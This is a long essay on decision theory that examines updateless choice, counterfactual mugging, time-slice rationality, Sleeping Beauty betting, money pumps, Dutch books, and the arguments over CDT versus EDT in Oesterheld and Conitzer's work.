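Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency, or wanting conflicting things at different times. A standard example is an impatient person who likes $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but much prefers $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. If they wait a year, that preference disappears. The agent in Nesov's puzzle is similarly inconsistent if before the toss they would want to pay, but after it they would want to refuse. Updateless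 agents avoid this because they keep the same ranking of policies throughout.

But the impatient person changes their mind without learning anything, whereas the agent who refuses Omega has learned how the coin landed. Sensible people often change their plans because of what they learn. So the comparison counts against refusing only if something is wrong with this particular change.

A commenter on Nesov's post argues for paying when the coin lands tails. The commenter imagines that it landed heads and that Omega apologises, saying it would have paid you $10,000 but predicted that you would refuse on tails. You would certainly wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before you know the result, the two meetings are equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, and if you do, you had better pay when tails comes up. Another commenter replies that Omega has already tossed the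 coin and the agent has already lost, so the argument addresses a different situation. As with the hitchhiker, Parfit would have accepted all of the first commenter's argument except the last step, that the agent should actually pay.

In a more ordinary example from the same discussion, two lottery tickets are left on sale at $100 each, and one of them must win $10,000. The seller comes to your house while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys a ticket for you. He picks the loser and later asks for his $100 back. Several people said they would owe him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to look after and would like him to do the same again. Nothing in the story suggests that Bob would have kept the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Omega is a stranger who will never come back, so most of what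 makes it natural to repay Bob is missing in Omega's case.

A blog post, *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018), compares paying Omega to giving to the poor. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich, and that the poor person had resolved, if made rich, to give to anyone who would have given to them. The post admits to skipping some complications, such as whether the poor person can really predict the rich one's thoughts. A bigger difference is that the poor person exists and needs the money, while the only person who could have gained from the agent's paying Omega is the agent as they would have been after heads, who doesn't exist. So someone can give generously to charity and still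 refuse to pay Omega.

Perhaps the best argument for paying uses a symmetric version of the puzzle, which LessWrong credits to Chris Leong and, independently, a pseudonymous writer, Cousin_it. Omega asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. People who always pay finish $9,900 ahead on either result, while people who always refuse get nothing, so we can tell which group does better without averaging over branches.

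In the comments on *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, a forum post about what such problems leave unspecified, the post's author objects that the best policy is to refuse on the side that came up and be someone who would have paid on the other, which yields $10,000. His opponent replies that an agent who refuses because they have seen the coin would have refused for the same reason on the other side, and so gets nothing. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that the agent should care about the other branch. If an agent is fairly sure they would reason the same way on both sides, paying is strong evidence that they are about to receive $10,000 in the actual world, so EDT recommends paying even if *w* is 0. Nesov's original puzzle offers no such prize on tails, so an agent who doesn't care about the other branch can pay in the symmetric version and still refuse in his.

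### Which earlier point of view?

Suppose the agent should choose as they would have at the start, without using what they have observed since. It isn't obvious when the start was. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* considers the moment of the decision, the agent's first conscious moment, and the beginning of space and time. Choosing from the moment of the decision seems to lead back to refusing, since by then the agent knows about the coin. Choosing from the beginning of space and time makes the choice depend on what someone would have wanted before anyone existed.

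People who work on updateless theories recognise the difficulty. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between staff of an AI research institute and a grant-making foundation, Abram Demski of the institute calls the choice of prior "a basic problem" with the theory. A prior is the set of credences an agent has before considering the evidence. Demski asks how much information the agent should use, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all or only a series of partly coherent states of belief. He says he has sometimes thought it reasonable to conclude that updatelessness is "doomed", in which case theorists would need another justification for paying Omega.

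The difficulty appears if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $100 because the first digit is odd, and says it would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been even. Nearly everyone knows the first digit is 3, and it would be silly to hand over $100 because one can imagine not knowing it. But if Omega uses the millionth digit, most people would have given even odds until they looked it up, and the updateless argument then seems about as good as it was for the coin. The two digits are equally fixed, but the agent has to forget more in the first case, and the instruction to choose from the start doesn't specify how far back to go.

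The prior also matters because of beings the agent might have met but didn't. One of Nesov's commenters imagines a rival, No-mega, that pays $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Let *p* be the chance, in the prior, that an agent who meets one of them meets No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. An ordinary agent who has met Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent still has to include it in the calculation. Another commenter answers that a third being could equally reward people who pay, so the imaginary rewards roughly cancel out. That is plausible, but it requires judging which imaginary beings are equally likely from a position the agent may never have occupied.

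Defenders of paying can partly answer the objection by considering only future coin tosses. An agent deciding today how to handle them doesn't need to imagine an earlier self. By the agent's present credences, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 per toss, which is good reason to adopt it. This is a good argument for agents who can keep to such a policy, but it does little to show that Nesov's agent, who hadn't thought about the matter before Omega arrived, should pay.

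### Rationality at a single moment

On the philosopher Brian Hedden's (2015) "time-slice" account, the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a moment, so that agent is not bound by any earlier plan. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses this account to argue against updateless choice. Your morning self and your afternoon self mostly share their values but have different evidence, and no single body of evidence is the right one for both, so they are two decision-makers. Rationality requires the afternoon self to take the morning self into account only as another agent they might need to coordinate with.

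So the two can each choose rationally and still produce a sequence of acts that neither of them chose and that is worse, by the values they share, than some other sequence. DiGiovanni describes time-slice rationality as an account of what it means to "win", and sees no independent reason to define winning from any perspective except the agent's own when choosing.

He discusses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and considers several objections:

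- The earlier self can simply decide to take one box. DiGiovanni agrees that they should do so if they can really bind the later self, and adds that nobody then needs an updateless theory to explain why. But merely intending something doesn't bind the later self, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.
- Rational people follow through on their intentions, and there is always some gap between forming an intention and acting on it. He answers that usually nothing relevant changes in the gap. With the transparent boxes, the later self has new information and a real decision to make.
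- People get their later selves to do unwelcome things all the time. They do, he says, but with help. Someone who has resolved to go to the gym has some momentum and a picture of a fitter body, and someone who has promised to keep a secret has a conscience. He can't imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes when the money is in plain view.
- The agent is choosing a policy, and one-boxing is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that it makes the most money only by the lights of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes, so the objection assumes that updateless choice is correct.

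DiGiovanni also answers people who ask why the hitchhiker doesn't just pay, when in the desert he would have spent a great deal to bind himself to paying. Imagine that the hitchhiker's mother, who values his life as much as he does, finds him safe in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Nobody would expect her to do it, although she too would have given far more to get him home. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker in the city is in the same position as his mother.

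The comparison shows that sharing the earlier self's goal is not enough to justify paying. Defenders of paying will answer that the hitchhiker's case is different because the driver was predicting his choice, not the mother's. That is a fair point against the analogy, but it relies on FDT's claim that he should reason as if his choice settled the driver's prediction. DiGiovanni denies that he should reason this way once he knows the outcome.

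Hedden's view has a drawback if people think of their lives as more than a series of moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* treats it as a puzzle when someone with lasting concerns makes a series of choices that serve those concerns very badly, though it allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for a person too fragmented over time to have such concerns. On the time-slice view, even a person with lasting concerns can serve them badly without being irrational at any moment, and DiGiovanni accepts this. However, it is not clear that refusing Omega serves anyone's lasting concerns badly. In the actual world, the person who refuses has $100 more for the rest of their life than if they had paid. Refusing looks like a failure only to someone who also counts how that life would have gone after heads.

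DiGiovanni grants that it may be reasonable to persuade yourself in advance that updateless choice is rational. But he worries about people who rely on this where it doesn't apply. They may have mistaken an intention for a commitment, or they may have had no earlier self who could have wanted to bind them.

### A change of belief or a change of concern

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist known for work on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that disagreements like this are better explained by what agents want than by how they should decide. He begins with a creature that pursues its goals sensibly every day, but its goals change completely at midnight. On Monday it tries to create beauty, and on Tuesday it tries to create joy. The creature isn't irrational to abandon beauty on Tuesday, although on Monday it would have liked to prevent the change.

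Christiano thinks that people change in a similar way when they learn things. Suppose that at 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. He doesn't mind whether he stubs his toe in the world where it rings or the world where it doesn't. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather that the version of him in the world without the bell had stubbed his toe.

Christiano changes the example to answer the objection that the agent's preferences were the same all along, because he always cared about what happened to him and at 8 only found out which world he was in. In the new version, someone duplicates the agent at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, in one of which a bell will ring. Before the duplication, the agent knows that both copies will exist and cares about both. After the bell, the copy who heard it cares mainly about himself. Christiano sees no reason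 to think there is a fact about which copy the agent would become, though someone could still insist that the agent was only uncertain about this. He thinks the remaining dispute is about words, because either the agent's preferences changed or they concern "the real me" and the meaning of that phrase changed.

With the transparent boxes, people who see that the big box is empty stop caring about the versions of themselves who would have seen it full. Before looking, they would have paid to prevent this change, or kept their eyes shut. But once it has happened, they have a good case for taking the $1,000.

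An altruist who would give the money away is in a different position. In the two cities, they will happily pay $1 so that the other copy gets $2, both before and after the bell, because either copy can do good with it. With a single city and a bell that might not have rung, the altruist also has to decide whether the people in the world that didn't come about still matter. Christiano thinks a mind could answer either way without being irrational. He says his own altruistic concerns are fairly stable in this respect, but his concern for his own experiences isn't.

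On this account, *w* is a fact about the agent, like a preference for Cardiff over Bangkok, and the theory of rational choice doesn't supply it. The argument is weakest where it moves from the two cities to the coin. Both copies exist in the two-city case, so neglecting one means neglecting somebody, whereas in Nesov's puzzle there is nobody to neglect. Still, people do sometimes care about things that never happened, and if we take ends as given, it is hard to say that they mustn't.

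The transparent boxes raise a further problem. A policy of leaving the $1,000 behind makes it more likely that people who see a full box exist, but it doesn't make those people better off, since they would have found the same money anyway. Nesov's coin, by contrast, lands heads equally often under either policy, so an agent with a *w* above 0.01 there simply cares about how well they would have done.

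In an interview quoted in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano calls the disagreement about updatelessness largely semantic, a matter of which questions interest people and how they use words such as "right". He has a point, since both sides agree that paying is worth $4,950 beforehand and −$100 afterwards. But two agents with different values of *w* will still give Omega different answers. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) offers a way to describe this difference without a special theory of rationality. It attributes the reason for paying to something like "cooperating with your past self", which it treats as separate from decision theory. An agent who values such cooperation could follow CDT and still pay Omega, much as a hitchhiker who minds breaking promises can pay the driver.

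### Sleeping Beauty and the price of a coupon

In the puzzles so far, everyone agrees about the probabilities. In another family of problems they don't, and the agent's concerns determine the choice there too. In one of them, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a potion that makes her forget Monday, and wake her once more on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed tails?

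"Halfers" say one half, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say two thirds, because Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails all feel the same to her and deserve equal credence. Their name comes from the third they give to heads. Counting frequencies doesn't settle the disagreement. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the coin lands tails in about 500, or half, but those 500 runs contain about 1,000 of the 1,500 wakings, or two thirds.

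In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) leaves this question aside and asks what Sleeping Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He assumes that each extra pound is worth the same to her, and that on Sunday she can commit her later selves to a price *x*, as long as they will remember the commitment and share her preferences.

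Suppose she adds up the gains from every waking. After tails she buys twice and makes 2(1 − *x*), and after heads she buys once and loses *x*. On Sunday her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. Now suppose she treats the two wakings after tails as two people and cares about how well they do on average. After tails the average gain is 1 − *x*, and her expected gain is

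½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = ½ − *x*

so she should buy only below £1/2. At a price of 60p, the Beauty who adds expects to gain 10p and the one who averages expects to lose 10p. Both use the same fair coin and know the same facts, but one behaves as people expect a thirder to behave and the other behaves like a halfer.

The values can do this because the second waking after tails has to enter the calculation somewhere. A thirder enters it as a probability, by giving more credence to tails. Someone who adds enters it as a value, by counting what happens after tails twice. It is a mistake to enter it in both places, and the danger depends on the decision theory as well. Armstrong points out that an evidential halfer generally makes the same choices as a causal thirder. The prices for a Beauty who adds up her gains show why:

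| | Causal: counts only this purchase | Evidential: counts both purchases after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in tails of 1/2 | buys below £1/2 | buys below £2/3 |
| Credence in tails of 2/3 | buys below £2/3 | buys below £4/5 |

We can't work out her credence from her paying 60p. If she had a credence of two thirds and followed EDT, she would pay 70p, though on Sunday she would have forbidden herself to pay that much.

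Armstrong next considers a selfish Beauty, and finds that selfishness is harder to define than altruism. He calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After heads only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. After tails both exist. If Sleeping Beauty is "physically" selfish, she cares only about her particular body, so nothing that happens in a world where only Snow White exists matters to her. If she is "psychologically" selfish, then after heads she cares about whoever exists, since that person is just like her, but after tails she cares only about herself.

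| What counts for Sleeping Beauty | Heads, she exists (1/4) | Heads, Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | £2/3 |
| The average | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Herself, by body | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | £2/3 |
| Herself, by psychology | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |

Two people who care only about themselves can disagree about the price because they have different ideas of what counts as the self. Armstrong would prefer to start with what an agent cares about and derive a useful idea of identity from that, reversing the usual order.

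If Beauty averages over everyone, the highest price also depends on how many other people there are. With *n* others, it is (2 + 2*n*)/(4 + 3*n*). That is £1/2 if there is nobody else, about 65p if there are ten others, and close to £2/3 in a large population. Halfers have a similar difficulty. They reason as if they had been picked at random from a "reference class" of observers. The boundaries of this class look arbitrary, yet enlarging it moves halfers' answers towards those of thirders. Armstrong traces the oddity in his own theory to the ethics of averaging, where it is at least familiar that adding bystanders can change which option is best.

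Armstrong's results depend on principles that a critic could reject. In one version of the story there is no Sunday, and a machine creates one or two people depending on the coin, so nobody could have made a commitment for them. Armstrong argues that they should choose as if someone had, because how a problem came about is irrelevant if the choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. He says that a Beauty who had forgotten Sunday wouldn't pay to have the memory restored before deciding. DiGiovanni's worry about earlier selves who never existed applies here. A strict believer in time-slices would also say that a forgotten commitment and a commitment nobody made are equally irrelevant. The selfish cases need another principle, which lets each Beauty assume that the other will choose as she does. Armstrong expects causal theorists to object to this principle, but thinks they would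 want other people, and their own future copies, to follow it.

Armstrong also still needs the coin to have a probability of one half. He uses values in place of the further probability that people assign after taking account of their own existence and position. Some will feel that he has changed the subject, since a Beauty with no money at stake can still wonder how likely it is that the coin landed tails. Armstrong answers that the usual arguments for having a definite credence fail when there are copies and lost memories, so there may be no correct probability for her to find.

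### Probabilities as degrees of caring

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, went further and suggested that *all* of an agent's prior probabilities may express how much the agent cares about each possible world. The formula for expected utility stays the same, but the number multiplying each world's utility now measures how much the agent cares about that world, and the agent no longer has to wonder which world is real.

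This is possible because choices depend only on the product of the two numbers. If an agent doubles the weight of one world and halves all the utilities in it, no choice changes. In the coupon example, a thirder who counts one purchase at a time calculates ⅔(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x*, and a halfer who counts both calculates ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*. The second sum is one and a half times the first at every price, so the two never disagree about whether to buy. A participant in the *MIRI/OP exchange* had heard someone describe updateless theory as including the view that only decisions and "probutilities", the two numbers merged into one, really matter.

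Dai's suggestion also answers the question about the two halves in Nesov's puzzle. The agent cared equally about the heads worlds and the tails worlds. On seeing tails, they learn that they are in a tails world, but this gives them no reason to care less about the heads worlds. In everyday life such an agent would behave much like anybody else. What people do after an observation usually affects only the worlds in which they make it, so the other worlds add the same amount to the value of every option and don't affect which is best. The agent would behave differently only when someone like Omega links an act in one world to a payoff in another.

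Dai's view has trouble with the fact that beliefs can be mistaken in a way that concerns can't. The forager was 20% confident that a mushroom was deadly. With the same utilities, eating it would be the better choice if the deadly worlds had less than 2/101 (about 2%) of the total weight. If a forager gives them 1% and eats it, most of us would say he is wrong about mushrooms. On Dai's view, he just doesn't care much about worlds in which mushrooms like this one kill people, and anyone who holds that ends are given has no grounds for criticising him.

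A defender can reply that the weights belong to whole worlds, including their laws and history. If the forager has watched friends die from such mushrooms, the worlds in which he has seen this yet the mushrooms are safe will be rather contrived, and he would have to care about those worlds far more than about simple ones, which would be bizarre. But the ordinary view has a similar problem, since a believer with a strange enough prior can also watch his friends die and stay confident that the next mushroom is safe, and the evidence alone won't refute him. The ordinary view can at least describe his prior as a bad guide to how things are. If the weights aren't a guide to anything, it is hard to explain why people should care more about simple worlds, or why a fair coin should make them care equally about heads and tails.

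People also seem able to tell the two attitudes apart in themselves. Someone can be certain that a stranger has died and care very little, or think it unlikely that their child is ill and care enormously. Their choices may determine only the product of the two, but it doesn't follow that they have only one attitude. Most people also believe that only one world is real. If they are right, an agent who gives the heads world its full weight after seeing tails cares about something that doesn't exist. If every possible world is real, someone else does receive Omega's $10,000, and the agent who pays does that person a favour.

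## What follows from avoiding certain loss

On Dai's view, nobody can criticise a forager for caring little about the worlds in which mushrooms kill people, but people could still criticise him for choices that were certain to lose him something and gain him nothing. Theorists who disagree about Newcomb's problem and Omega mostly agree that a rational agent doesn't choose an option that is sure to leave them worse off than another they could have chosen. If winning only means avoiding such options, it seems that people can apply this standard without first judging what matters.

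Even the rule against choosing an option that is sure to turn out worse than another needs some care. In the table for Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, but one-boxers answer that the columns are not independent of the choice. In other cases, every option is worse than some other. If a benefactor will pay any sum you name, you could always have named a larger one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, relies on the narrower principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. He uses it to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, conditions on preferences that together guarantee that an agent ranks options by their expected utility.

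### Money pumps

His first example comes from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A university offers a candidate three possible contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth more to them than $500. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 is worth more to them than the rank. They hold contract A. The dean charges them $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. They end up with the contract they started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

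A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this candidate treats each choice as the last they will ever make. Gustafsson agrees that the standard version is unconvincing. A candidate who knows the dean's plan can reason backwards from the last exchange. They would accept the third exchange, so accepting the second would mean ending up with A and $60 less, and they would rather have C and $20 less. So they make the first exchange and stop, with a contract they like better than the one they started with.

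Gustafsson therefore uses a different series of offers, which the dean announces in advance:

1. For $20, the dean will end the meeting and leave the candidate with A.
2. If the candidate refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B at no charge.
3. If they refuse that too, he will offer to exchange A for C at no charge.

The candidate would accept the third offer, since they prefer C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get them C, but they prefer B, so they would accept the second. Refusing the first would then get them B. They prefer A, even with $20 less, so they pay because they foresee their later choices. They could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. With enough rounds, Gustafsson can make the candidate pay over $1,000,000.

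On Hedden's time-slice account, this might happen without anyone choosing irrationally, just as two selfish prisoners can each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson answers that the prisoners want different things, whereas the candidate has the same preferences throughout the meeting and knows what they chose earlier, so the candidate's successive selves should have no trouble coordinating.

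The argument needs several further assumptions. One is that if you prefer one thing to another, you would pay some price, however small, to get it. Another is that if preferences would lead to certain loss in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may think it very unlikely that they will ever meet someone who would exploit them. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. He doesn't claim that circular preferences are likely to do any harm. Someone could have them all their life and never lose money as a result, so the argument isn't really about doing well.

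The most contested assumption is that a choice should depend only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. McClennen's resolute chooser would plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan. Gustafsson replies that at the third offer this person would be keeping A despite preferring C, all things considered. If they no longer preferred C, they would have given up their cyclic preferences, as the argument recommends.

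A candidate could also say that they hate being exploited, so "A and $20 less" is a worse outcome if they could have had A for free. Broome wanted to restrict this relabelling, and Gustafsson restricts it too. He thinks it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. He acknowledges that this substantially limits what people may prefer, and that a purely formal decision theory has no such limits. But many people do mind being exploited, and if we take ends as given, it is hard to see why they shouldn't.

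The same assumption implies that once Parfit's hitchhiker is in the city, the possibility of dying in the desert should not affect whether he pays, because it can no longer happen. Anyone who thinks he should pay because FDT recommends it therefore needs a different argument against circular preferences.

### Dutch books

Philosophers make similar arguments about credences, called Dutch book arguments, which they trace back to Ramsey. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could buy the same two tickets from them for 80 cents and collect $1. They are safe from a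 certain loss only if the two credences add up to 1, as the laws of probability require.

The argument assumes that an agent's credence in rain sets the price at which they would buy or sell the ticket. It also assumes that they value two tickets together at the sum of what they would pay for each alone. Somebody with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain could notice that the pair of tickets is worth exactly $1 and refuse to pay more. A defender of the argument can answer that this person is still inconsistent, because they value the pair at $1 but the separate tickets at a total of $1.20.

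Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves people free to believe almost anything. Someone with credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain avoids certain loss to a bookmaker just as well as someone with the reverse, even under a clear sky. A forager who is 99% confident that a deadly mushroom is edible also avoids certain loss, as long as he is 1% confident that it isn't.

### An offer that followers of CDT accept

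Arguments of this kind usually support expected utility in general, without favouring CDT or EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use one against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no way to randomise that she can't predict.

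| | Seller expected box 1 | Seller expected box 2 | Seller expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences that the seller expected box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes is full with a probability of one half or more. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying that box is at least

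½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

But the seller foresees the purchase three times in four, so whichever box the buyer takes is full only a quarter of the time. The buyer's average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Followers of EDT calculate in this second way and buy nothing.

Gallow's game with two doors had a similar structure, but the player there had to open one of them, whereas this buyer could have walked away. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes the case more serious than Newcomb's problem, where followers of CDT miss a fortune but never hand over any money. If followers of CDT will give money to anyone who can predict them, other people have a reason to learn how. That weakens the objection, which some people raise against Newcomb's problem, that nobody is likely to meet such a predictor.

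A causal theorist can object that the figure of −$0.25 comes from EDT's formula. Because the two camps disagree about what to expect, Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A buyer who follows CDT knows they will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so they pay. They could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Followers of EDT would pay too if they knew they would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the trouble seems to come from the later choice.

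Followers of EDT can also suffer a certain loss. In Wells's game with the cheque and the light, they pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then take the box free. If they had looked at the light and taken the same box, they would have been exactly $2,000 better off however the coin landed. Earlier, in 2015, Conitzer published a Dutch book against followers of EDT, based on the Sleeping Beauty problem. So avoiding certain loss doesn't by itself decide between the two theories.

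### What causal theorists can reply

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies on behalf of CDT, including that nobody could predict causal theorists well enough. The seller needs to do only slightly better than chance, however. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses about 5 cents on average. People are often that predictable. By October 2020, one computer program that plays rock, paper, scissors against people had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

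The buyer could make money by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But standard CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing it, because tossing is never better than taking the box they think is more likely to be full. A seller who can see the toss could also respond by emptying both boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so the buyer would choose without it and lose as before.

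A causal theorist might do better to defend the purchase. If a buyer walks away, the seller has probably foreseen it and put $3 in each box, so the buyer could have made $2 by taking either. None of the three options is "ratifiable", which means that none still looks best under CDT once the buyer supposes that they will choose it. So a causal theorist can say that any choice the buyer makes will look like a mistake. That is true, but walking away is the only choice that costs the buyer none of the money they already had.

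Causal theorists can also say that people may reasonably judge a choice differently at different times. They already say this about Newcomb's problem, where the agent should commit to one box if they can do so before the prediction, but take both if they choose after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that defence there, because the agent can influence the prediction at the earlier time but not at the later one. The buyer's influence doesn't change in this way between Monday and Tuesday. Their view changes only because on Monday they count Tuesday's purchase as evidence about the boxes, as they would any other future event, while on Tuesday they treat it as their own free choice and don't.

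Someone who accepts the time-slice view can reply that the buyer on Monday cannot control what happens on Tuesday, and that 20 cents is a reasonable price for protection. This reply is consistent, but awkward for anyone persuaded by money-pump arguments to accept expected utility. As Oesterheld and Conitzer say, it would be odd to follow such arguments that far "but no further".

A causal theorist could instead change the theory so that on Tuesday the buyer follows whatever plan he would have chosen on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, but he would still lose on average if someone offered him the boxes without the Monday step. It is also unclear what he should do if his wife, who has the same beliefs and shares his bank account, makes Monday's decision.

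A more promising change is to let the buyer have a range of credences instead of one exact credence in each prediction. Suppose some credences in the range make box 1 probably empty and others make box 2 probably empty. If the buyer judges each option by the credences that are worst for it, each box looks like a bad purchase and they buy nothing. They will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 on every credence. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's own account, then, a two-boxer with imprecise credences can refuse their offer, although they call it "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT".

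### What avoiding loss leaves open

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that avoiding certain loss does very little to determine how an agent should think. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a certain candidate wins an election, and an agent has imprecise credences in a win, ranging from 0.4 to 0.6. The ticket's expected value then ranges from $4 to $6. A rule called maximality excludes an option only if some other option is better on every credence in the range. The rule therefore permits the agent to buy the ticket for $5 and then sell it for $4.80, for a certain loss of 20 cents.

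Clifton and DiGiovanni suggest avoiding this with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which applies to whole plans. Making both exchanges is worse than keeping the $5 on every credence, so the agent excludes that plan. They can then either keep the money or hold the ticket. They might judge each plan by the credence least favourable to it, which favours keeping the $5, or try to minimise their greatest possible regret. They could also ask which plan better respects their moral principles. The agent avoids a certain loss with any of these methods.

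An agent who keeps the $5 behaves like someone who thinks the candidate has a 45% chance. Clifton and DiGiovanni say that arguments from certain loss require only that an observer could describe the agent's choices as maximising expected utility with *some* credences and utilities. The agent need not have those credences or perform that calculation. A commenter on the post suggested that the 45% should at least fall within the agent's range of credences. The reply was that the figure is only a mathematical device for describing behaviour and doesn't have to be a reasonable belief.

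Gustafsson thinks that an agent who can't rank two options is open to exploitation. His argument also applies to the ticket. Suppose the agent has $5, and an exploiter announces these offers:

1. The agent can pay 20 cents to end the game, and keep $4.80.
2. If they refuse, they can pay 40 cents to end the game, and keep $4.60.
3. If they refuse again, they can exchange the $5 for the ticket, which ends the game.
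4. If they refuse that as well, they must choose between $5 and the ticket with 20 cents less.

At the last step, the agent might choose either option. Refusing the ticket at the third step could therefore leave them with the ticket minus 20 cents, and couldn't get them anything they prefer to the ticket, so a cautious agent takes the ticket. At the second step, they might either pay 40 cents or go on to the ticket. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave them with $4.60, and couldn't get them anything they prefer to $4.80. So they accept the first offer and pay 20 cents, although they could have finished with $5.

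An agent who compares whole plans and keeps to one avoids this problem, but Gustafsson's assumption that only reachable options matter rules out this defence. In the comments on *Winning isn't enough*, a reader asked whether agents would still be safe if they made a new plan at every step. The reply was that they would also have to exclude plans that were worse from their earlier point of view. So whether imprecise credences are safe depends on whether rational agents should look back in this way, and on the time-slice view they need not. The modest idea of winning is therefore beyond dispute only for a single choice at a single time, and most arguments that rely on it involve several choices.

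Another commenter thought that comparing plans might guide people more than Clifton and DiGiovanni allow. Suppose someone can't tell whether a charity does more good than harm, and is about to read a report that is equally likely to raise or lower their opinion of the charity. Giving $2,000 if the report is favourable and nothing otherwise is better than giving $1,000 either way, because the average gift is the same and more of the money is given when the charity's prospects are better. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the person should spend time on the report at all. Clifton and DiGiovanni's side pointed out that research has side effects, which may be as hard to evaluate as the charity.

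Avoiding certain loss also does little to constrain utilities. Someone might prefer two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, yet refuse to accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar. Expected utility theory with finite utilities rules this out, because a small enough chance of death would always be worth taking. Gustafsson has no money pump that makes such a person lose for certain. He can show only that they would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small. He considers that irrational too, but someone who puts survival before everything else may not.

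### Long runs and past success

If avoiding certain loss is too weak a standard, it is natural to ask for good results over time. Some methods of learning come with a proof that they do well in the end. The usual example is a gambler with a row of slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. Let μ be the average payout of the best machine, and let r₁ to r_T be what the gambler wins in the first T turns. The average regret is then

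μ − (r₁ + … + r_T)/T

Under a good method, this shrinks towards zero as T grows, even for the least favourable set of machines, and theorists compare methods by how fast it shrinks.

Proofs that average regret shrinks to zero assume endless attempts and visible results. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, have neither for the catastrophes they hope to prevent. They can observe only substitutes for those outcomes, and they need further assumptions to draw conclusions about the outcomes themselves. Even with slot machines, convergence alone is a weak standard, because a gambler who wastes the first million turns and then plays perfectly also meets it. The speed of convergence matters to someone with only a few turns, but how much depends on what they stand to lose.

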